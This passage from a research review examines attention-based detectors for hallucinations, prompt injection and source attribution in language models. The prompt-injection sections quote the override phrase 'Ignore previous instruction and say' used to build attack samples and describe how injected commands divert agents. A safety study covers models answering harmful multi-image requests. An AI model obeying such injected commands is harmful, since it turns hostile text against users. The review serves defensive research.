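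Binkowski and colleagues also report that the Laplacian values differed significantly in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for attention scores. However, they counted each head's ten largest values as separate examples. This gave the test ten times as many data points, which weren't independent, so the two percentages aren't a fair comparison.

### One head per layer

Vazhentsev and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach with RAUQ, a method that uses one head from each of the middle layers and needs no labelled examples. They noticed that some heads usually attend strongly to the previous token but stop when the model makes something up. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1-8B answered "falcon" instead of gloves and a dagger, and one head's attention to the previous token dropped sharply at that word. The rest of the answer mostly follows the question's wording,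 so the drop could also mark a word that the model had to supply itself, whether or not it was correct.

In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token. It then computes a confidence for each token from the token's probability $P_i$, the head's attention weight $a_i$ on the previous token and the confidence of that token:

$$c_i = \lambda P_i + (1-\lambda)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}.$$

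With $\lambda = 0.2$, a token probability of 0.5 and a previous confidence of 0.8, an attention weight of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.68. If the weight drops to 0.3, the confidence falls to 0.29. The final uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of the token confidences, from the layer where that average is highest.

Averaging all the heads in a layer largely hid the difference between right and wrong answers, so the choice of head matters. That choice was also fairly stable, with the same head chosen most often for both translation and conversational questions in 11 of the 13 layers used in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that the same heads attend to the previous token across tasks. It is weaker evidence that these heads are the best at detecting errors, since RAUQ picks them without checking whether answers are right.

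Adding attention to token probabilities improves the prediction of correctness only slightly. Averaged over four models and three kinds of task, RAUQ had an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity, which uses only the probabilities. For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, giving attention even less influence. They also replaced the attention weights with scores from a gradient-based method, and RAUQ worked almost as well, so the signal may not be specific to attention.

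Most of the errors that RAUQ rated as confident were common misbeliefs. This points to a limit of any method that relies on a model's confidence, because training can also make a model confident in a falsehood.

### Reading attention maps as images

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, used a vision model to find attention patterns instead of choosing a measure in advance. They took attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, hid half of each map, and trained an autoencoder called AP-MAE to fill in the missing parts. They then used AP-MAE's internal representations to sort each head's maps into clusters of similar patterns. A classifier used every head's cluster to predict whether StarCoder2 had completed a piece of Java code correctly.

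Half of the completions were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. It did best at predicting whether the model had placed the end of a line correctly, and was right only 55% to 60% of the time on names and text strings. A few heads accounted for most of the classifier's success, but they differed between tasks. The signal became more concentrated in larger models.

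Katzy and colleagues then zeroed heads with extreme SHAP values while the model retried 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. In the largest model, the best setting for line endings produced a net gain of 271 correct completions, or 13.6% of the 2,000. Zeroing too many heads made every answer wrong.

These heads clearly affect the output, but how they affect it couldn't be inferred from the sign of a SHAP value. Zeroing a few heads helped whether their patterns had predicted correct answers or errors. The gain would probably be smaller in normal use, where a model that is usually right has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to lose.

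### Sharper attention in unsafe answers

Sharper attention can also accompany a worse answer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, tested 19 vision-language models on harmful requests hidden in the relationship between several images. For example, a request might show a secure building and then a secretly taken photograph, and ask what happened in between. In four of the models, they found that unsafe answers had lower attention entropy on average than safe ones, meaning that attention was more concentrated. In the two models that reason before answering, the difference was mostly in the early part of the answer. They found no clear difference when they put the harmful request in a single image.

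Chen and colleagues suggest that a model working near the limit of its ability may focus on solving the puzzle and neglect safety. They note that their evidence is correlational.

A simpler explanation is that attention is sharper when a model engages with the task. Few of the safe answers were real refusals. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the four models, 72% of safe answers were evasive and 23% came from misunderstanding the request, while fewer than 1% correctly explained why the request was harmful. The entropy analysis excluded answers shorter than 1,000 characters, which would remove many refusals. The comparison was therefore largely between detailed harmful answers and long, vague ones. If sharp attention accompanies competent work, it could predict both correct answers to trivia questions and successful answers to harmful requests.

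### Length, difficulty and sinks

Longer texts can make attention more diffuse even when a head gives the relevant word the same score. Suppose the exponential of the score is 7 for that word and 1 for every other word. With three other words, the relevant word gets a weight of 0.7 and the trace is 0.48. With thirty others, its weight falls to 0.19 and the trace rises to 0.94.

Text length could account for some of HeadEntropy's success on models that reason first. Ostmeier and colleagues allowed at most 768 generated tokens, and they removed truncated answers from the training data but not from the test data. A model that reaches the limit before answering is marked wrong, and its text is among the longest. On MedMCQA, Qwen3-8B wrote 505 tokens of reasoning on average and got only 39% right, while Llama-3.1-8B got 50% without reasoning first. We would expect this if Qwen3-8B often reached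 the limit. Text length wasn't among the nine baselines, so it is unclear how much HeadEntropy adds to a token count.

Katzy and colleagues avoided this problem by making every input exactly 256 tokens long. Their accuracy of 55% to 70% isn't directly comparable with an AUROC, but it shows that attention patterns carry some information about correctness when length is fixed.

In the safety study, unsafe answers to multi-image requests were shorter than safe ones in three of the four models. The largest difference was in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where unsafe answers averaged 639 tokens and safe answers 811. Chen and colleagues did not adjust entropy for length, so length could have contributed to the entropy difference in that model. It can't explain the result for GLM-4.1V-9B, whose safe answers averaged 2,480 tokens and unsafe answers 2,487.

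Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. An obscure question might make attention diffuse whether or not the model answers it correctly. HeadEntropy would then be detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers. That would still help in deciding what to check, but not in choosing between two answers to the same question. Ostmeier and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted correctness from the question alone. A good test would be to sample several answers to each question and see whether attention is sharper in the correct ones.

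Finally, like other measures of concentration, HeadEntropy doesn't distinguish attention to a relevant word from attention to a sink. If a head shifts its attention from a sink to several relevant words, HeadEntropy counts the change as a sign of error.

Sinks seem to contain much of the information that these detectors use. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SinkProbe, a detector built on sinks. On Llama-3.2-3B, it had an AUROC of 0.845 on school maths problems and 0.758 on open-ended questions. The best rival attention-based detectors scored 0.835 and 0.754, and these differences were within the normal variation between runs. Recomputing HeadEntropy without the sink tokens would show how much of its signal comes from heads becoming idle rather than focusing on relevant words.

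## Can the place attention goes reveal a hallucination or an injected instruction?

Entropy measures how concentrated a head's attention is, but not which words receive it. For some errors, knowing which words receive attention should be more informative. A model summarising an article may be making things up if its heads mostly attend to the sentence it has just written. A model asked to translate an email may be about to obey a command in the email if its heads attend to that command. Researchers have built detectors for both cases.

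### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started this line of work with contextual hallucinations, in which the prompt contains the right information but the model writes something the prompt doesn't support. At each step, they compute two averages for every head. One is the attention weight per token on the context, and the other is the weight per token on the text the model has written so far. The lookback ratio is

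$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar\alpha_{\text{context}}}{\bar\alpha_{\text{context}} + \bar\alpha_{\text{new}}} .$$

Suppose the context has 400 tokens, the model has written 20, and a head puts 0.8 of its attention weight on the context and 0.2 on the new text. The average weight per token is 0.8/400 = 0.002 for the context and 0.2/20 = 0.01 for the new text, so the ratio is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.01), or 0.17. If half of the context weight moves to the new text, the ratio falls to 0.03. Attention spread evenly over all 420 tokens would give a ratio of 0.5.

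The context normally includes the first token, so weight on an attention sink counts as looking back. In the example, the ratio would still be 0.17 even if 0.6 of the 0.8 were on the sink. A trained classifier can partly allow for this by learning what is normal for each head.

One such classifier, Lookback Lens, averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the averages (1,024 of them in Llama-2-7B) into a logistic regression. Chuang and colleagues trained it on the model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles, after GPT-4o had marked the hallucinated parts. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) wrongly describes the method as needing no labelled data.

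The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of a probe on the hidden states of layer 28 and that of an entailment model, which uses only the text to classify whether the source supports the answer. In the easier test, each stretch of text is either entirely hallucinated or not hallucinated at all. In the harder test, the detector scores every window of eight tokens, as it would have to during generation.

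| Detector | Marked stretches, same task | Marked stretches, new task | Windows, same task | Windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, trained on questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens, trained on summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, trained on questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states, trained on summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |
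| Entailment model, tested on summaries | – | 0.766 | – | 0.571 |
| Entailment model, tested on questions | – | 0.586 | – | 0.618 |

On windows, the hidden-state probe does much better than the lookback probe on the task it was trained for, but worse on the other task. Ostmeier and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used both kinds of probe to predict whether answers were correct. On a new dataset, AUROC fell by 0.176 for the lookback probe and 0.299 for the hidden-state probe. Hidden states contain far more detail about the particular text, so a probe has more to overfit. But 0.66 is still weak for a detector that would have to work on unfamiliar tasks.

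The signal is spread fairly widely across attention heads. When Chuang and colleagues kept only the ten heads with the largest coefficients, the AUROC on marked stretches fell from 0.853 to 0.712 in one direction of transfer, but only from 0.820 to 0.792 in the other. Some heads had negative coefficients, so the answer was more likely to be sound when they attended to the model's own text. Chuang and colleagues suggest these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. A later method, TOHA, relies on a small set of heads, according to *Large Language Models Hallucination*.

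### Choosing among continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve the model's writing. The model writes eight continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the model carries on from the one with the highest score. The detector scores continuations rather than single tokens because all the possible next tokens at a given step share the same attention pattern, so it can't choose between them.

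Using Lookback Lens, a detector trained on 1,000 other news summaries, to choose among eight continuations raised the share of accurate summaries on the XSum dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. An entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples did about as well, at 59.0%. Hidden-state probes trained on the same 1,000 summaries gave 47.5% to 48.9%, so having eight continuations to choose from doesn't explain the gain. It might explain more of the smaller gain on questions, from 71.2% to 74.2%, since the hidden-state probes reached at least 73.0% there. A random choice among the eight would have been a useful control.

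This is a good use for an imperfect detector, because it needs only a ranking and no threshold for raising an alarm. The method selects text without changing the model's attention, so it doesn't show that attending to the article made the summaries accurate. Testing that would require reweighting the attention.

### AggTruth and the choice of what to count

Lookback Lens counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) counts only attention to the passage that should support the answer, so it normally leaves out the attention sink at the first token. The simplest of its four versions adds up each head's attention to the passage. The others measure how similar the attention of the heads in a layer is, how widely each head spreads its attention over the passage, and how far each head's attention is from the layer's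 average.

AggTruth also corrects for timing by describing each token with the attention from the following step. The attention pattern that produces a token is fixed before the model picks the token, so it can't reflect that choice.

Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B with their own prompts. These are the AUROCs on tasks that the detectors were not trained on:

| Detector | Questions to XSum | Questions to CNN/DM | Summaries to HotpotQA | Summaries to Natural Questions |
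|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| AggTruth sum, selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |
| AggTruth sum, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |

Lookback Lens was close to chance when transferred from summaries to questions, far below the 0.66 that Chuang and colleagues reported. The third row somewhat overstates AggTruth's performance, because Matys and colleagues chose their head-selection method by its results on the test sets. When it used all heads, AggTruth did worse than Lookback Lens on XSum but kept its large advantage on questions.

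On newer models, AggTruth usually transferred better than hidden-state probes. When trained on summaries and tested on HotpotQA, probes on the later layers of Gemma-2-9B scored below 0.5. But on the same test, a hidden-state probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.860, compared with 0.766 for the best version of AggTruth.

### Moving a detector to another model

A detector that takes one number per head can't be applied directly to a model with different heads. To move theirs from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B, Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear map from the larger model's 1,600 ratios to the smaller model's 1,024. On marked stretches from new questions, the transferred detector scored 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the larger model.

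Those two models are close relatives. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in matching places had a correlation of 0.04. Their own detector, LEMON, treats the text as a network of tokens linked by attention, and gives nearly the same weight to a pattern whichever head in a layer produces it. They trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six:

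| Detector | Average AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens, with heads matched between models | 0.571 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

An earlier network of this kind, from *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), scored only 0.481, apparently because it depends on the order of the heads. LEMON also receives token probabilities, so attention accounts for only part of its advantage over them. A version trained only on the probabilities scored 0.645, and one trained only on attention scored 0.656. Adding attention to the probabilities raised the score by about 0.05.

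All these methods need access to the attention weights of the model that wrote the answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) avoids this by running the source and the finished answer through a separate open model. The method uses 18 features, one of which is each head's attention to the source. It could work for text from any model, but it tests whether the answer fits the source and doesn't show what the original model attended to.

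### Attention Tracker

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model should only process, such as a web page or an email. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Certain heads attended strongly to the user's instruction when the text was harmless, but their attention moved to the injected command when there was one. This shift, which they call the distraction effect, was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

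To find these heads, they asked GPT-4 for 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say" and a random word. They then measured how much weight each head put on the instruction with and without the attack. A head qualifies if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its weight on normal text and 0.20 under attack. With standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03, it passes, because 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44 is more than 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the two sides would be 0.36 and 0.44, and the head would fail.

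The focus score is the average weight that the chosen heads put on the instruction, and a low score signals an attack. Hung and colleagues tested it on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on a smaller dataset from the company deepset. Two trained text classifiers each did well on one dataset. Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on the deepset data, while Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 and 0.90. Asking the model itself whether the text was safe gave AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.92.

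In Llama-3-8B, the rule picked 0.3% of the heads, or about three. These heads reached 0.986 on the deepset data, while averaging all the heads gave 0.821. This signal is therefore much more concentrated than Lookback Lens's. Heads chosen with the crudest attack also worked against other attacks, and in Qwen2 the heads with the largest shifts were similar across three datasets. The selected heads don't carry over between models, so each new model needs its own selection.

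### Longer texts and agents

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on agents, which read the output of tools such as email and banking software. They also tested AttnDA, which uses every head and gives more weight to those whose attention differs more reliably between normal and attacked text. The last two columns show results after training on examples from the same dataset.

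| Test set | Tracker, heads from made-up sentences | Tracker, heads from similar data | AttnDA, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original method was barely better than guessing, and choosing the heads again hardly helped. One reason may be that the selection rule keeps only heads that attend less to the instruction during an attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads attended more to the instruction during AgentDojo attacks, and AttnDA can use these heads. But the AgentDojo results come from just 51 examples, including the training data, so the figure of 0.94 is very uncertain.

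When Kawasaki and Lee trained on one dataset and tested on another, Attention Tracker averaged 0.75, AttnDA 0.79 and a hidden-state classifier 0.58. This resembles the result for hallucinations, but the hidden-state classifier had little data and used only the last layer.

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) got far better results with a stronger hidden-state probe. They trained it on 20,000 texts of up to 10,000 words and used held-out data to choose the best layer. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each detector flagged and the share of attacks it missed, averaged over the paper's test sets. PIGuard and PromptGuard are trained text classifiers, while PromptArmor prompts a language model to look for injected instructions.

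| Detector | False alarms, short texts | False alarms, long texts | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 98.5% | 55% |
| PIShield (hidden states) | under 1% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 0% | 70% |
| PromptGuard | 44% | 34% | 9% |
| PromptArmor | 1% | 2% | 46% |

Attention Tracker flagged nearly every long text, harmless or not. Hung and colleagues had found that the focus score fell only slightly as the data grew longer, but even a slight fall can cause false alarms if it takes harmless texts below the threshold. A different threshold for long texts might fix that, but it couldn't fix the AgentDojo result, where attacked and harmless texts had overlapping scores. Even on the four short datasets, Zou and colleagues found no single threshold that kept both false alarms and missed attacks low.

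Two other papers propose changing how the detector handles its input. *AlignSentinel* (2026) argues that averaging a few heads discards too much information, so it trains a classifier on the full attention maps instead. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports better detection after narrowing a long context to the three passages that most influenced the output.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Most of these tests count an attack whether or not the model obeyed it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) separated the attacks the model obeyed from those it didn't, and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. They adapted the detectors to a common prompt format, so the results aren't an exact test of the original detectors.

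| Model and detector | Attacks the model obeyed | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Attention Tracker | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Gemma-4-26B, PIShield | 0.821 | 0.980 |

A model has to use an injected command to obey it, so it makes sense that attention to the command would be higher when the attack works. PIShield learns to detect whether an instruction is present, and a blatant one may be easy to detect but also easy for the model to refuse. Some of the attacks that Attention Tracker missed in other studies may therefore have failed and done no harm.

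This is still a correlation. Gupta and Tembey point out that successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording, length or type. A better test of cause would be to move the heads' attention back to the user's instruction and check whether the model stops following the injected instruction.

The choice of detector depends on what it is for. A company that wants to know who is attacking it needs to detect failed attempts too, while one that wants to keep an agent from sending money to a stranger cares mostly about the attacks that would work.

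### False alarms in use

Injected instructions are probably rare in most of the text a model reads. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 texts a day and 10 contain an attack. PIShield, at its average error rates of 0.5% for false alarms and 1.4% for missed attacks, would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 50 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be false. At the threshold Zou and colleagues used, Attention Tracker would raise over 9,800 false alarms if the texts were long. If the texts were short, it would raise almost none but miss about seven of the 10 attacks.

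Many benchmarks are too small to measure false-alarm rates this low. Kawasaki and Lee, for example, had 992 attacks but only 16 harmless cases from InjecAgent, so one false alarm would change the rate by about 6 percentage points.

Hallucinations are more common than injected instructions, but the detectors for them are weaker. We can estimate their false-alarm rates from AUROC if we assume that the scores of sound and hallucinated windows follow bell curves of equal width. Lookback Lens has an AUROC of 0.66 on a new task, so catching 80% of hallucinated windows would mean flagging about 60% of the sound ones. On a familiar task, where its AUROC is 0.85, it would flag about 27%. A 27% false-alarm rate might be tolerable if an alarm only makes the model try another continuation, but not if a person has to review every flagged window.

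Any of these detectors may also fail on inputs that someone has designed with the detector in mind.

These methods also take extra memory and time. Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store the full table of weights, and Matys and colleagues note that AggTruth can't run with these implementations. Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise in peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes on a prompt of 2,048 tokens, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for the hidden-state classifier. Attention Tracker uses only the last token's weights, so storing just those should avoid most of this increase. LEMON slowed Llama-2-13B by 6% to 8%.

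Security companies have taken an interest in these methods. HiddenLayer sponsored Kawasaki and Lee's study, and Gupta and Tembey work at Operant AI, but both papers report benchmark tests rather than use in a product. Hung and colleagues point out that usually only the developer of a closed model can read its attention weights. Customers could therefore use such a detector only if the developer ran it or gave them the scores.

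## Can attention show which earlier words a model used?

Someone reading a model's summary of a long document may want to know which sentence led to a particular claim. Researchers usually say that a source (a passage, a sentence or a single token) influenced the output if the model would have been much less likely to write that output without it. Finding out for certain requires rerunning the model without the source, so attention is useful here if it can predict the result.

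A passage in the prompt can support a model's answer but have almost no influence on it. For example, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France will give the same answer if the prompt also includes an encyclopedia entry that supports it.

### Measuring influence by removal

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this task context attribution and proposed a method that works on one answer at a time. It removes random sets of sources, records how likely the model is to write its original answer each time, and fits a linear model that gives each source a score, so that the scores of the remaining sources add up to a prediction of how likely the answer is. The results are good, but every new answer needs its own set of runs, typically between 32 and 256.

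Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to avoid those runs by learning from attention once and reusing the result. They noticed how much heads differ. When Phi-3.5-mini was asked about a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, one head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his kicks. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words, so an average over all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest.

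Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$. The score of a source $s$ for an output $Y$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s), \qquad a_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij},$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the total weight the head puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the output.

Suppose there are two heads and two sources. Source A contains the answer, and source B is the opening sentence, which includes the attention sink. Head 1 gives A 0.6 of its weight and B 0.1, while head 2 gives A 0.1 and B 0.8. Averaging the heads gives A 0.35 and B 0.45, which ranks the wrong source first. With coefficients of 1 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2, A scores 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.61 and B scores 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18. The next table compares the two sets of predictions with some invented ablation results.

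| Sources kept | Probability of the original answer | Predicted by average attention | Predicted by weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| A only | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the log-odds of the answer, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The predictions aren't probabilities, and their scale doesn't affect the correlation. In this example the correlation is 0.69 for average attention and 0.98 for the weighted version.

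Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Each ablation dropped each source with a probability of one half, by blocking all heads from attending to it. AT2 uses one coefficient per head, so it needs just 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. The coefficients started equal, so training began from plain average attention and moved away from it only where that better fit the ablation results. The project's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, links to ready-made coefficients for several popular models.

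### How well the learned weights predict removal

The study used two measures. The log-probability drop is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the five highest-scoring sources are removed. In the example above, removing only the top source would lower it by 2.25 nats if weighted attention is used to choose that source (A), and by 0.02 nats if average attention is used (B). The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random ablations. In the example, it is 1 for weighted attention and 0.8 for average attention.

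Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), with 400 examples from each. They also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, tracing its final answers back to the reasoning it had written first. Average attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. On every model, including Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as the per-answer method with many ablations, and it consistently beat average attention and a gradient-based score. AT2 scored a new answer in less than half the time of one run of the model, even when it had to recompute the attention weights.

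Both measures score a method on how well it predicts the effects of ablations, which AT2 learns to do. A more independent test used HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages but only two are needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asked the model again. This improved its answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by the per-answer method with 32 ablations. They had trained AT2 on HotpotQA for this test.

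### Why the coefficients transfer

AT2 did about as well with coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, as with coefficients learned from the task at hand. It transferred better than most of the detectors in the previous section. One likely reason is that AT2's input contains no words. Each coefficient can reflect only a head's tendency to attend to text that matters, so AT2 can't memorise subject matter. Some heads, such as retrieval heads, also perform the same function across different texts. And AT2 uses tens of thousands of ablations to fit about a thousand coefficients, which leaves little room for overfitting.

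*Citation Failure* (2025) describes AT2 and two other attention-based citation methods, ICR and QRHead, as the same weighted sum over heads, with different ways of choosing the weights. AT2 treats the effects measured by ablation as the ground truth and uses attention only to estimate them with less compute. This supports much of the 2019 critics' case, because without the ablations nobody would know which heads to trust, or that plain averaging was unreliable on Phi-3.5-mini.

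A large coefficient doesn't show that a head passes on information from the text it attends to. A head that attends to the right sentence and writes nothing is just as useful to AT2 as one that copies the answer. The ablations support the claim that the source text affects the output, but the link between the heads and the output is only a correlation.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits of AT2. It adds up separate scores, so it can't represent sources that can substitute for each other. If a date appears twice in a prompt, removing either mention may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer. Because the model computes attention before it picks a token, AT2 also can't separate the evidence for the chosen token from the evidence for close alternatives. LOCOS, which scores heads by their effect on one token's logit, doesn't have the second problem.

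### Images in reasoning models

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason in writing about a picture. Their tool, VSTREAM, divides the picture into regions of similar content and blocks the model's attention to random sets of them. It then learns one coefficient per head to predict how much each blocked set lowers the log-probability of a reasoning step. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B over five kinds of task:

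| Method | LDS | Drop from removing top 5 regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| TAM (activation maps) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP (backward pass) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores get 0.31 rather than 0, probably because any set of positive scores predicts more damage when more regions are missing. Average attention adds very little to that baseline. VSTREAM's lead over the two slower methods is small, so its main advantage is speed. It can show which regions mattered while the model is still reasoning.

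The coefficients transferred less well than in AT2's text experiments. Those learned on one kind of task had an average LDS of about 0.59 on the other four, compared with 0.72 on the kind they were learned on. Training on a mixture of tasks brought the average back to 0.72, and coefficients learned only from natural images scored 0.67 on medical scans. Kang and colleagues trained separate coefficients for each model.

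They also replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network that had 256 times as many parameters, which raised the share of variation explained ($R^2$) from 0.65 to 0.67. The weighted sum therefore seems to capture most of the information these attention features hold about ablation effects, but about a third of the variation in those effects remains unexplained.

Concentration in these scores also wasn't a dependable sign of hallucination. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, influence was slightly more concentrated on a few regions when the model hallucinated an object (0.228) than when it answered correctly (0.209) or made some other mistake (0.196). These groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06. Kang and colleagues also describe cases in which the maps for hallucinated text were diffuse.

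### Choosing 2% of the heads without ablations

Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, select heads without any training. They use the raw scores that a head computes before softmax. Let $X$ be a score between a generated token and a prompt token, and $Y$ a score between two generated tokens. The head's relative contextualization is the average of

$$\max(X - Y,\, 0).$$

If the prompt scores are 5 and 1 and the scores within the answer are 3 and 2, the four differences are 2, 3, −2 and −1. Negative values count as 0, so the average is 1.25. A high value means that parts of the prompt often score higher than the model's own recent text. This measure resembles the lookback ratio, but it weights every prompt token equally, so a single attention sink in a long prompt should have little effect.

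For each answer, Mahapatra and colleagues kept the 20 highest-scoring heads of Llama-3.1-8B, about 2% of the total, and used them to pick the passage that an extract came from. Their accuracy on QuoteSum, a set of summaries with marked sources, was 93.9%, compared with 90.5% using all the heads. On VERI-GRAN the figures were 79.4% and 77.9%, a gap that could easily be chance with 200 examples. Using the 20 lowest-scoring heads, accuracy was 29.5% on QuoteSum and 2.8% on VERI-GRAN.

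A few well-chosen heads are enough for this task, although using every head lowers the score by only a few points. The number of high-scoring heads also depends on the task, with about nine times as many for summarising meetings as for answering simple factual questions. None of these tests removed a passage to see whether the answer changed, so they show that the chosen heads find the right source but don't show that the model depended on it.

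### When removal and evidence disagree

Removing a source can't show that the model used it if the model could have done without it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, built 1,987 cybersecurity questions with six passages each. Three passages came from text on which they fine-tuned a model, and three came from text it had never seen. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean they were identical.

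Whether this instability is a failure, as Trinh and colleagues consider it, depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a model has learned a fact and no longer needs the passage, a low score correctly reflects the passage's influence. It misleads only readers who take it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer. The log-probability drop and LDS can't reveal this mistake, because they also rely on removing text.

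In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) aimed to find the evidence that supports an answer rather than the text that influenced the model. They worked with System One models, which are language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of answers without writing anything first. Like AT2, their method learns a weighted sum of attention. It is trained to predict leave-one-out effects, which are the changes in the answer's probability when one sentence or table row is removed. They compared the sentence or row that the method ranked highest with evidence that people had marked for 3,279 questions.

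Jevidence's first choice matched the marked evidence more often than that of leave-one-out, the method it learned from, in 20 of 24 models. It added only 2% to 7% to the running time. The two methods performed about equally well when a single sentence could change the answer. Jevidence did better when the evidence appeared twice or the model could answer without the text, which suggests that attention heads still attend to relevant sentences the model doesn't need. Jevidence also beat AT2 at finding marked evidence, mainly because it includes attention from the positions just before the last one.

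Better agreement with people doesn't make these scores more faithful. Jevidence often found the evidence for the right answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one, which helps someone check the answer but doesn't explain the mistake. In another test, the models had to judge whether a proposed figure was correct, and Cheng and colleagues replaced the figure with the letter "x". The evidence Jevidence selected barely changed, while leave-one-out matched the marked evidence much less often. A model can reject "x" without using the financial report, so the evidence may have had little influence, as leave-one-out indicated.

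### Receiver heads in written reasoning

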